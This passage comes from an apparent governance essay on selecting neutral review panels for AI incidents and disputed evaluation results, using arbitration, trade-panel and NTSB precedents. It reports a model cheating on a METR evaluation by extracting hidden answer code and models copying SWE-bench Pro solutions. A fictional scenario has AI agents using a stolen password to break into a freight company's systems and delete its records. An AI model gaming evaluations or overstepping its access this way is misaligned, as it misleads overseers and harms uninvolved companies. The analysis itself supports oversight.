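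Deadlines limit these tactics. The Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services' summary of awards includes a school custodian who lost a grievance for filing it after eight months when the contract allowed 30 days. A party with a few weeks to spare could still wait for one unwelcome name to pass in the rotation or, near the end of a term, for a replacement. Brix's and Solarin's terms both end on 1 January 2027.

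Repeat parties are best able to work out whose turn it is. Law Enforcement Labor Services represents members at more than 275 agencies, so it learns of many assignments through its own cases and can often predict the next one. A small county that fires one deputy in ten years will know much less, unless the bureau publishes every assignment as it is made.

The parties can also settle after they learn the arbitrator's name. In a letter about a dismissal in Goodhue County, the Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services (2025) named the arbitrator and asked both sides to report any settlement before the hearing. Settling at that point is cheap. Under the Bureau's *Arbitration Policies*, the arbitrator charges $500 if the parties drop the case after the assignment, plus $1,000 if they cancel a hearing with less than 28 days' notice. The parties split these fees, so each pays at most $750. One day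 of the arbitrator's work costs $2,000.

A settlement needs both sides' consent, and what each will accept depends on which arbitrator is assigned. If a union thinks a fired officer has a 60% chance of reinstatement before one arbitrator and 20% before another, it will ask for much more when the first is assigned. An arbitrator's reputation can therefore affect the terms of cases that settle before she rules.

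A developer would often control the timing better than a police union does. It can decide when to dispute an evaluation, and it could raise a trivial dispute first to use up the turn of a reviewer it wants to avoid. It has less control over when an incident happens, though it may have some choice about when it reports one.

### Rotation or a fresh draw

Drawing a new name for each case after the filing is final removes the advantage of timing the filing well. The table compares the two methods for a roster of six.

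| | Rotation | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correctly guessing the next reviewer | 100% | 17% |
| Chance that a given reviewer gets none of the next six cases | 0% | 33% |
| Possible panels of three | 2 | 20 |
| What an outsider needs to check an assignment | The list and the previous assignment | A draw that anyone can repeat |

These figures assume that nobody has a conflict of interest. Rotation gives everyone the same amount of work and is easy to check. But it is a poor way to fill panels of three, because the first three people in alphabetical order would always sit together, followed by the last three. A developer whose friends made up a majority of one group would only have to wait for that group's turn.

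Shuffling the order after every sixth case doesn't fully solve the problem, because once five people have had their turn, everybody knows who is left. A separate draw for each case, using the kind of verifiable lottery described earlier, avoids this but makes the workload uneven. An institution could even out the work over a year by giving people who have sat recently a smaller chance in the next draw, though this would make the result slightly easier to predict.

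Under either method, the parties can still settle once they know who has been chosen. They are entitled to do so in a private employment dispute. But an AI incident may concern the public, and a developer that dislikes the choice should not be able to end the inquiry by paying the harmed organisation. The rules could let the parties settle the compensation claim while the panel continues its inquiry.

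Any fixed order also needs a rule for exceptions. In August 2024 the Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services (2024) issued an amended appointment that assigned Brix to a dismissal case in Brooklyn Center. Outsiders can't judge such a change, or the exceptions that federal appeals courts make, unless the official responsible writes down the reason.

### Who chooses the six

When the parties can't strike anyone, whoever fills the roster has most of the power over who hears cases. In Minnesota that person is the commissioner, whom the governor appoints. Two of the six arbitrators' terms end in January 2027, two in January 2028 and two in January 2029. A commissioner who wanted a different kind of arbitrator could replace four of the six in about a year by letting their terms run out.

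Arbitrators can serve more than one term, which gives them a reason to care what the commissioner thinks of their awards. The arbitrator who reduced the Mower County dismissal in 2024 was no longer on the roster by February 2026. Nothing suggests that the award was the reason, and he may well have wanted to leave. But the law does not require the commissioner to explain why an arbitrator was not reappointed, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell if one was being punished for an award.

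The state can also be a party. In the State Patrol case, one state agency, Minnesota Management and Budget, was the employer, and another appointed the arbitrator, who upheld the dismissal. This shows why a public authority should not appoint the reviewers when its own conduct may be at issue, as a regulator's could be after an AI incident. It is not evidence that the arbitrator in that case was biased.

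A larger roster makes each appointment less important. With six arbitrators, one bad choice affects a sixth of all cases. A rival 2020 bill in the Minnesota Legislature would have had the governor appoint at least 25, reducing that share to 4% or less, but it would not have stopped a governor from picking all of them for the same leaning. Washington's roster falls in between, with at most 18 places. PERC announced in September 2026 that it meant to appoint up to six people at its first meeting of 2027. If it appoints all six, that meeting will fill at least a third of the roster.

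### The case for letting the parties choose

Many arbitrators think letting the parties choose the arbitrator is what makes arbitration work. Stephen Befort, an arbitrator and law professor, puts this first among the features that distinguish arbitration from a court case. According to a summary of one of his articles in dwkcommentaries' *Dispute About Arbitration for Terminated Cops*, public agencies only keep the lists of arbitrators, and the union and the employer together decide who hears the dispute. A union that helped choose the arbitrator can hardly claim that the employer rigged the hearing.

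Strikes also provide quality control. If an arbitrator misunderstands contracts or takes a year to write an award, parties strike her and she soon stops getting work, without anyone having to prove anything against her. Under Minnesota's rotation, she would keep getting every sixth case, and the parties would have to pay her, until her term ended or the commissioner removed her.

The police unions have a simpler objection, which is that they think they lose more often now. If that is true, the old system may have favoured officers or the new one may favour employers, and eight awards are too few to tell which. Either way, the objection shows that a party can use a procedure for years without coming to trust it. Minnesota can tolerate this distrust because the law gives the unions no alternative, but a developer could leave a voluntary AI panel it didn't trust.

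Defenders of rotation have a better answer on quality. Someone neutral can remove incompetent reviewers if the parties have a proper way to complain. For its ordinary lists, the Minnesota bureau already lets a party request an arbitrator's exclusion for a substantial conflict of interest. The party must give detailed reasons in writing, the arbitrator can reply, and any exclusion lasts one year. The same procedure could cover repeated delays or serious technical errors. It would take more effort than a strike, but it would protect reviewers from being removed just for being thorough.

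An institution could also let the parties remove a reviewer if they both agree. This would preserve the most useful part of a strike system, which is removing people whom everybody considers incompetent. But after an AI incident, the developer and the harmed organisation may both want to avoid a thorough reviewer, so even a joint request should need a reason that a neutral official accepts.

Some reforms limit what arbitrators may decide without changing how they are selected. Oregon requires police departments to set out in advance the range of punishments for each kind of misconduct. As Rushin describes the law, an arbitrator who finds that the misconduct happened can't change a punishment within that range. This makes a friendly arbitrator less useful to the officer, although the arbitrator can still decide that the officer did nothing wrong.

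### How the United States stalled the sugar panel

Under default appointment, the parties can choose panel members but lose that right if they do not use it in time. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had such a rule, and a dispute over sugar showed how it could fail.

Under NAFTA's Chapter 20, a panel of five decided whether a government had broken the agreement. The two governments first tried to agree on a chair. If they could not, they drew lots, and the winner chose a chair who was not its own citizen. Each government then picked two citizens of the other country. If a government did not pick in time, a lottery filled its places from a roster of up to 30 people.

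A government that wanted no panel could still block one by refusing to choose. The United States, Canada and Mexico had to agree by consensus on everyone on the roster, and in 2000 they had no agreed roster, so the lottery had nobody to draw from. Governments could propose other people, but either side could strike anyone who was not on the roster without giving a reason.

In August 2000 Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel because it believed the agreement entitled it to sell more sugar in the United States. The United States did not appoint its panellists, and no panel ever sat. From January 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt American producers of corn syrup. The United States challenged the tax at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a government can't prevent a panel from forming, and won in 2006. Mexico argued that a NAFTA panel should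 hear the dispute, but the WTO's judges refused to give up the case. The two governments settled the wider dispute later that year.

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, closed the main gap in NAFTA's rules. Each country names up to ten people for the roster. If the three countries can't agree on the full list within a month of the agreement taking effect, the people they have named make up the roster anyway. If the country facing the complaint refuses to take part in the lottery over the chair, the complaining country can choose one from the roster.

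NAFTA's Chapter 20 produced three panel reports in 26 years, while the equivalent chapter of the USMCA produced five by the end of 2024. The new rules probably helped, but governments may also have brought more cases because the WTO's appeal system had broken down. The sugar dispute shows why the pool for an AI panel should be filled before the first case. If a developer must approve the pool, it can block every panel by withholding approval.

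### The WTO's Director-General

At the WTO, the Secretariat, its permanent staff, suggests people for a panel of three to the two governments in a dispute. Under the rules, a government may oppose a name only for compelling reasons, much like a challenge for cause. In practice governments reject names freely, and nobody rules on whether their reasons are compelling. If the governments have not agreed on the members within 20 days after the WTO establishes the panel, either government can ask the Director-General to complete it. The Director-General consults both governments and the chairs of the relevant WTO committees, and must announce the panel within ten days of the request.

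The Director-General has appointed some or all of the members of well over half of the WTO's panels. Governments may simply disagree about whom to appoint, but knowing that the Director-General can step in probably makes them less willing to compromise. A government that expects the Director-General to choose someone acceptable loses little by rejecting every name. It can also tell voters that it did not choose the panelists who ruled against it.

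The deadline limits the delay only if one of the governments requests the appointment. If both would rather wait, the delay continues. That is reasonable in a trade dispute between two governments, but after an AI incident the appointment should be automatic, because both parties might prefer to have no panel.

Commercial arbitration often lets the parties choose but provides a default if they fail to. Under the arbitration rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, when the two sides can't agree on a sole arbitrator, an outside authority normally sends both the same list of at least three names. Each side then has 15 days to strike as many names as it likes and rank the rest. If no name remains, the authority appoints someone at its own discretion. A party that strikes everyone on the list therefore gives up its influence over the choice.

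### Who might capture the appointer

An appointing authority makes blocking harder but gives interested parties someone new to influence. A large AI developer could influence the authority without bribery, because the authority might rely on the developer for technical advice, hire from it, or hope for its continued cooperation. If the authority is a government official, the developer can lobby the politicians who appoint that official. Governments have their own interests too, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025 showed.

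Parties can also block the selection of the person who appoints the panel. WTO members choose the Director-General by consensus, and the job was vacant for six months from September 2020, partly because the United States would not support the leading candidate. The United States had already blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, which lost its quorum in December 2019. Governments could still get panels after that, but a country that lost could appeal to a body with too few judges to hear the case. If filling a post requires every party's agreement, any party can stop the process, even when there is a default method for appointing the panels themselves.

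The simplest protection is to give the appointer less to decide. One body can admit people to the pool before any case arises, and a lottery can assign them to cases. An appointer who has to use judgement, for instance to match reviewers' skills to a technical incident, should publish each choice and the reasons for it. People could then check whether cases about one developer keep going to the same few reviewers. A named deputy should take over if the post is vacant or the appointer has a conflict of interest.

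## Forming a panel for an AI incident, step by step

This example is fictional, including its numbers. A developer's AI agents manage computer networks for paying customers. One Monday, several agents use a stolen password to enter the systems of a freight company that has no dealings with the developer, and they delete its shipping records. Forty warehouses stop work for two days. The agents were running on a cloud company's servers. The regulator that approved the developer's safety plan in the spring now wants three independent reviewers at work by Friday.

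### Saving the evidence first

Logs can disappear in less than an afternoon, which is too little time to choose three reviewers properly. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes that a response team spend the first six hours securing logs, recording model versions and restricting access, before anyone tries to explain what happened. The developer will reach the evidence first, and it has strong commercial reasons to settle on a story quickly. Xiyue describes the proposal as early-stage and asks for criticism.

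The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes incident response as mainly the job of the affected developer's own teams. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also advises companies to build relationships with outsiders before an incident occurs. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give developers at most 24 hours to notify a government agency.

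In the illustration, the developer must notify a permanent, independent review office within 24 hours. It does so on Monday evening, and a duty officer copies the logs that night without interpreting them. Once a safe copy exists, choosing the reviewers can take four days. The office needs legal power to copy logs against a developer's wishes. One bill in the US Congress would give such power to a new five-member investigation board, which could subpoena evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

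The law should also make the review start automatically. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that under the proposed ROOT CAUSE Act, a majority of the new board would have to vote to open an investigation, using published criteria. A developer that can't influence who sits on the board could still lobby its members not to open a case.

Definitions can also prevent a review. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill, would cover only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). This limit would not exclude the freight incident, because the agents were doing ordinary work, but it would probably exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

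### Who keeps the pool

The review office keeps a pool of thirty specialists, whom it admitted before the incident. The regulator can't keep the pool, because the panel may find that the regulator should never have approved the safety plan. The developer has no say in admissions, which avoids a deadlock like the one over NAFTA's roster.

The office also needs protection from the government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's members were dismissed in 2025, and four Democratic senators then asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to bring the board back, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports. The head of the review office therefore has a fixed term, and reviews already under way continue after a change of government.

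Thirty sounds like plenty for a panel of three, but many of these people have ties to one of the companies or are busy.

### Which ties exclude a reviewer

On Tuesday the office asks everyone in the pool to confirm their ties and say whether they can start on Friday. Pool members already update a declaration every six months, so this takes hours rather than weeks. The table counts each person once, under the first reason that applies.

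| Reason for exclusion | People |
|---|---|
| Worked for the developer in the past three years | 4 |
| Owns shares or options in the developer | 2 |
| Depends on a current grant or contract from the developer | 2 |
| Works for a rival developer | 5 |
| Has a similar tie to the freight company or the cloud company | 3 |
| Can't start this week | 4 |
| **Still eligible** | **10** |

Excluding shareholders is easy to defend because a bad finding could cost them money. Grants are harder to judge because the money may pass through a university or a charity. The rule here is based on the original source of the money.

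Rivals' employees are the most difficult group. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2023) proposed that outside members of the Cyber Safety Review Board should take no part in a review in which their employer has a financial interest. A rival arguably has one, because a harsh report could send it customers. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, has a narrower rule. It would create a board to develop evaluations of AI models and exclude members from decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". A rival's gain from a harsh incident report is indirect, so that wording might allow its employees to stay.

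The illustration excludes five people who know from daily work how such agents behave, partly because they would see a competitor's confidential code.

The three-year limit on past employment is a judgement too. Six of the ten remaining specialists worked for an AI developer earlier in their careers, so a lifetime exclusion would leave four people. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board faced the same difficulty because cybersecurity experts move back and forth between government and private companies. A reviewer's earlier findings or public criticism of the developer do not count as ties.

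### Who counts as a party

The developer and the freight company have a stake in the finding. So does the cloud company, since the panel may ask why its systems did not detect the agents breaking into another network. The regulator will want to defend its approval of the safety plan. Hundreds of the freight company's customers also lost money, but the office can't give strikes to all of them.

The office could treat the first four as parties and give each the same number of strikes, but it first has to check whether the list is long enough.

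### How many names the list needs

The office can calculate the shortest workable list:

names needed = seats + (parties × strikes each)

The list must have at least as many names as there are seats and strikes combined, so that enough people remain even if no two parties strike the same person. With three seats and four parties holding two strikes each, that is 3 + (4 × 2), or 11 names. The office has only ten, so if all eight strikes fell on different people, two reviewers would be left for three seats.

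Only a third of the pool is eligible and available, so every name on the list requires about three people in the pool.

| Who strikes | Strikes each | Names needed for three seats | Pool needed if a third are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Two sides | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| Four parties | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Four parties | 2 | 11 | 33 |
| Four parties | 3 | 15 | 45 |

These figures leave nobody in reserve and are based on one incident at a time. If the same companies are involved in a second incident while the first panel is still working, seven eligible people remain, exactly enough for two sides to have two strikes each. If a third incident occurs while both panels are working, only four remain, too few for each side to have even one strike.

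Grouping the parties into two sides, with the developer and the cloud company on one and the freight company on the other, cuts the number of names needed from 11 to seven. The regulator gets no strikes. It loses little if it wants strict reviewers, because strikes can't keep anyone on the list. It shouldn't have strikes if it wants reviewers who will go easy on its approval of the safety plan.

Giving each of the four parties one strike would also require seven names, and the office would not have to group the parties. But if three of the four wanted lenient reviewers, they would hold three-quarters of the strikes. Grouping prevents this only if the office groups the parties correctly. The developer and the cloud company, for example, may blame each other for the stolen password and disagree about whom to strike. Under the rules, they share their strikes and lose any they can't agree on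 by the deadline.

Suppose that four of the ten eligible people can reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs. A random panel of three would include none of them one time in six. The office can prevent this by reserving a seat for one of the four, but it then has to apply the list-size rule to that seat separately. If two sides have one strike each, the office needs three candidates for the seat, so four are enough. Four parties with two strikes each would require nine.

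### From Tuesday to Friday

The office chooses a random draw with one strike for each side. Rotation would be quicker, but the developer might time its report to get the panelists it prefers. The 24-hour limit makes this harder, but it starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and outsiders may struggle to establish when that was.

| Deadline | What happens | If someone does nothing |
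|---|---|---|
| Tuesday evening | Pool members confirm their ties and availability | The office leaves them out of this case |
| Wednesday, noon | The parties submit challenges for cause | They lose the right, unless new facts emerge |
| Wednesday, 6 pm | A neutral official rules on the challenges and publishes the final list | A deputy takes over |
| Wednesday night | The numbers from a public lottery pick five names, in order | The office uses a reserve lottery that the rules already name |
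| Thursday, 5 pm | Each side secretly submits one strike | It loses the strike |
| Friday morning | The first three people left on the list take the seats | The next person on the list takes an empty seat |

Nobody can stop the process by staying silent. The rules name the lotteries long before any incident, so the office doesn't have to announce them during the week. If both sides strike the same person, four names remain and the first three still take the seats.

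In this arrangement, an outside authority appoints someone only when the list runs out. Suppose two of the five people drawn fall ill on Thursday, after both sides have submitted their strikes. The office draws replacements from the other five eligible people. If they too are unavailable, a retired judge named in advance in the rules appoints someone and publishes her reasons.

A panel member may have to leave after work has begun. Under Warner's bill, the chair of the board nominates a replacement, from the same category of members where possible, and a majority of the board approves the choice. This is reasonable for a large standing board, but on a panel of three, the two remaining members would choose the third, and if they agreed with each other, they could pick someone who shared their view. The review office instead makes a new draw from the reserves. Neither side gets another strike,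 because giving each side one would require three more names to fill a single seat.

The office publishes the pool, the rules and everyone's declared ties before any incident. On Wednesday it adds the list of eligible people, the reasons for exclusions and the method of the draw, and on Friday it names the panel. It reveals who struck whom only after the final report, to avoid resentment on the panel. Over several cases, the public could then see whether a developer always strikes the people best at reading logs.

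### Access and clearance as a hidden veto

A developer that has failed to keep a reviewer off the panel can still deny her access to the code by setting terms she cannot accept. For example, it could require each panel member to sign a confidentiality agreement that bans work for competitors for two years. A university researcher who earns part of her income from consulting could not sign this. The public record would show that she withdrew, although the developer had in effect removed her.

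Security clearance requirements can have the same effect, but a government decides who gets clearance. Suppose the freight company carries military cargo, so some of its records are classified, and only four of the ten eligible reviewers have clearance. The requirement removes six people, three times as many as the two sides can strike together. It also leaves too few reviewers for each side to strike one, since that requires five.

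Under Warner's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days after a member's appointment to decide whether to restrict the member's access to classified information. Any member whose access is restricted, or who is refused a clearance, would have to leave the board. The clause sets out no grounds for a restriction. This would matter more for a panel reviewing a regulator's mistakes than it does for a board that designs evaluations, because the government could use the power to remove a critic from the panel.

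Secrecy can be a concern, because a reviewer might leak the details of a method for breaking into networks or take what she has learned to a competitor. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. By that argument, officials should do the reviews themselves, but this would make it much harder for anyone to review the government's own part in an incident.

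Most of the remedies for restricted access have to be in place before an incident. The office can start the clearance process when someone joins the pool, and everyone can sign the same confidentiality agreement, which developers cannot change later. If a developer still objects to one person seeing certain material, it must describe a specific risk, and the neutral official rules within a day, as with a challenge for cause. The panel could let two cleared members read a classified file and tell the third what it implies. The panel should state in its report what it could not see and who refused access.

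### Letting the parties help without deciding

The office has excluded everyone with recent ties to the developer, including the people who know its software best. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faces a similar problem after an air crash, since nobody knows a Boeing aircraft as well as Boeing's engineers do. It lets those engineers help establish the facts but not decide the cause. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency relies on outside help because its roughly 400 employees deal each year with about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water.

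An NTSB investigator chooses the parties, the companies and agencies that help with an investigation. The parties have no say in who investigates. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, a party's staff, activities or products must have been involved in the accident, and it must be able to supply qualified technical staff who, as far as possible, were not directly involved. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, has a right to take part.

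Each participant signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which excludes lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. It also forbids the parties from withholding relevant information. They may mark a record as commercially sensitive, but they still have to hand it over. An AI panel could adopt the same rule, reading confidential records in full but limiting what it publishes from them.

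The parties' staff join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and covering one aspect of the accident. Everyone in a group signs its notes, and members write any objections next to their signatures. The group's leader then drafts a factual report, and the parties comment on its accuracy. They may also submit their own account of the cause, which the NTSB puts in a public file, but they take no part in the agency's analysis. Five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, make the final decision. They vote on the probable cause, and they take turns accompanying investigators to major accidents (NTSB, 2024).

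The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation and still keep its help. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists non-public information about the investigation into a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and speculated about the cause. Boeing kept its party status, but the NTSB cut off its access to investigative information and barred it from questioning other parties at a hearing, according to AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement*. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) adds that the agency threatened to remove Boeing as a party if it broke the rules again.

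Critics have long objected that the system relies on the companies most likely to be sued. Its defenders reply, as Salon (1999) reported, that every party has a conflict of interest and that these conflicts balance out. Their argument is most convincing when the parties blame each other. An airline will point out a manufacturer's mistake, but neither company has a reason to mention a mistake that embarrasses both.

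The NTSB's chairman commissioned a study from RAND, a research organisation, because of these conflicts. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the arrangement works well in most circumstances, but warned that the conflicts could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. The problem was growing, because a major crash could now bring a company larger damages claims and more harm to its reputation, and the NTSB's findings mattered more in court.

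RAND wanted experts from government laboratories and universities to become full members of investigations. Six years later, these experts still mostly played a supporting role, according to *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006), a report for Congress. Under its guidance for parties, the NTSB still keeps outside consultants off its working groups except in extremely rare cases.

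Keeping the parties out of the analysis doesn't stop them from lobbying the people who decide. According to Elias, a former NTSB chairman reported that both American Airlines and Airbus, which had built the plane, put intense pressure on board members after American's flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001. She said that lobbying had delayed investigations but had never changed a result. However, the board voted, over the objections of two members, to reorder the causes that its staff had listed. The new order gave more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training. It also matched the report's new safety recommendations, so the vote doesn't prove that lobbying worked.

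In the illustration, the developer could lend the panel two engineers, and each of the other companies could lend one. The engineers would explain the logs, sign a record of the facts and leave before the panel discussed causes. The panel would need a stricter version of the NTSB's rules, because three reviewers can't supervise engineers as closely as the NTSB's investigators do. The developer could also control the evidence more easily, since it runs the systems that produced the logs, whereas aviation investigators can examine the wreckage themselves.

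RAND's remedy may suit AI better than it suited aviation. The four people who could not start on Friday might still have a few hours to check the developer's explanations. The five employees of rival developers would also be good at this, but they would have to work from extracts with the confidential code removed.

### The same incident under four rules

The ten eligible candidates range from candidate 1, the most lenient towards developers, to candidate 10, the strictest. In the first case, the two sides want opposite things and know how strict each candidate is.

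If the developer has to approve each reviewer, it can refuse people until the panel consists of reviewers 1, 2 and 3. With alternating strikes, the office draws seven names and each side strikes two. In the draw with few strikes, the office draws five names and each side strikes one. Under rotation, the next three people on the list serve, and the list's order is unrelated to how strict they are.

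The result changes if both sides want lenient reviewers, as they might if the freight company fears questions about how its password was stolen. Both sides then strike the strictest candidates. The last two rows of the table give the chance that at least one of the three strictest candidates gets a seat, assuming the sides strike different people.

| Test | Developer's approval | Alternating strikes | Draw, one strike a side | Rotation, no strikes |
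|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan strikes | No limit | Two a side | One a side | None |
| Tactical strikes | Not needed | Useful if both sides dislike the same people | Less useful | None |
| Blocking | Easy | Possible at each of four turns without deadlines | Hard | Hard |
| Pressure on the pool | Reviewers gain by pleasing the developer | Reviewers may fear a developer with many cases | The same fear, but weaker | Whoever fills the pool has more power |
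| Competence | The developer can choose experts or avoid them | Strikes can remove an expert | Needs a reserved seat | Needs a reserved seat |
| Panel ready | When the developer agrees | The next Wednesday, at a day per turn | Friday | Thursday |
| Acceptance | Developer likely, freight company doubtful | Likely on both sides | Uncertain | Least likely from the developer |
| Strict member, sides opposed | 0% | 29% | 50% | 71% |
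| Strict member, both sides want leniency | 0% | 0% | 8% | 71% |

The figures measure only how far each rule lets the parties exclude a minority view, not the quality of the panel, because a strict member is not always a better one. The 71% for rotation is an average over many possible orders, but the parties know the real order in advance.

Strikes also favor the more experienced side, and this may be the developer's fifth review and the freight company's first. Suppose the developer strikes the strictest candidates, and the freight company then strikes at random from the rest. The average panel member would score 4.1 on the ten-point scale with two strikes each, and 4.6 with one strike each. If both sides knew the candidates equally well, the average would be 5.5. A paid adviser for the freight company would narrow the gap.

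### What the office gives up

None of the four rules is best on every test. The case for each choice depends partly on evidence from other fields and partly on reasoning that nobody has tested on AI incidents.

| Choice in the illustration | What it costs | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike a side | A biased reviewer whom nobody could remove for cause may stay | Brokerage firms' advantage fell when the regulator limited strikes | AI developers would have a similar advantage |
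| A draw instead of rotation | One more day and an uneven workload | Rotation's predictability follows from simple arithmetic | Developers would time their reports to exploit it |
| Excluding rivals' employees | Five skilled reviewers | None that compares panels with and without them | Rivals would be biased or misuse what they saw |
| Engineers from the parties | The panel may absorb their view of events | RAND judged that this works well in most air crash investigations | Three reviewers could supervise them well enough |
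| Silence forfeits a right | A party may lose its say through a genuine mistake | Brokerage arbitration already works this way | A deadline of one day is long enough |

The speed of the procedure is its least certain part, because the forfeiture rule in brokerage arbitration gives parties 20 days, while this procedure gives them one. A small freight company with its warehouses at a standstill could easily miss Thursday's deadline, while the developer has lawyers ready. If the logs are safe, the office could let the weaker side ask once for two more days. The regulator preferred Friday, but a panel that starts the following Tuesday with better-chosen reviewers may well finish just as soon.

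The choice also depends on whether the panel has legal power to obtain evidence. If the developer can refuse to cooperate, the office may have to offer a second strike in exchange for access to the logs. The list would then need seven of the office's ten names, and the chance of seating any of the three strictest reviewers would drop from 50% to 29%. If the panel can compel evidence, the office could keep to one strike a side or allow none.

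## Panels for disputed evaluation results

A developer that objects to an evaluation result may dispute the facts of a run, such as whether its model cheated. It may accept the facts but reject the scoring rule, which decides how much each run counts. It may also argue that the test conditions held the model back or that the tasks were faulty. Evaluators and rivals can raise the same objections when a score looks too good. All of these questions came up in 2026, and each time an organisation that ran or used the test settled the question itself.

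### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it. In July OpenAI blamed the low score on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

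Five weeks later ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published results for GPT-6 Astra under both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, but does not say whether OpenAI's complaint led to the second test. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening. Press reports then mistakenly compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same mistake.

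Both scores can be right. The standard harness tests every developer's model the same way, so it suits a ranking. OpenAI's settings are closer to what its customers use, so they are a better guide to what the model could do after release, including anything dangerous. But a ranking becomes misleading if only one developer gets its preferred harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. A panel would need to know what the score was for before deciding which conditions were correct.

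ARC Prize decided to publish and label both kinds of score from now on, and nobody outside the organisation ruled on the question. Under its testing policy, board members and staff with an interest in a lab take no part in decisions about that lab. Three professors review the policy but not each result, and the policy describes no appeal for a developer that disputes a score. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 a run, but ARC Prize lists the 62.7% run at $26,098, so a rival could also fairly ask whether its own model had the same allowance.

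### Three ways to count cheating

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated such runs.

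| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Because the independent test could not settle the question, METR relied partly on the developer's own figures.

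METR made these decisions itself, although OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's staff also had to approve METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### A developer audits the test

In SWE-bench Pro, models must change real software so that it passes hidden tests. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

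OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests demanded details missing from the instructions, so correct work failed, and others were so weak that incomplete work passed.

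Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes must have come from broken tasks.

Some models may also have passed by cheating. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the software's edit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

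OpenAI's audit is more credible because it contradicted the company's own earlier advice. But OpenAI also competes on coding tests, and it used its own filter to choose which tasks the engineers saw. If a developer published such an audit just after a rival had taken first place, readers would have good reason to want a second opinion.

### Appeals over computer speed

Organisations that measure the speed of computers, such as the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), have more detailed appeal procedures. SPEC's members are mostly computing companies. Under its rules (SPEC, 2024), a committee reviews each submitted result, usually over two weeks. The lead reviewer should not be a supplier of technology that affected the result. If the committee votes that a result breaks the rules, the submitter can appeal to a steering committee, and both sides send in their arguments. SPEC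 will then publish the result only if more than two-thirds of those voting on the steering committee support it. A submitter that loses can appeal once more, to the board.

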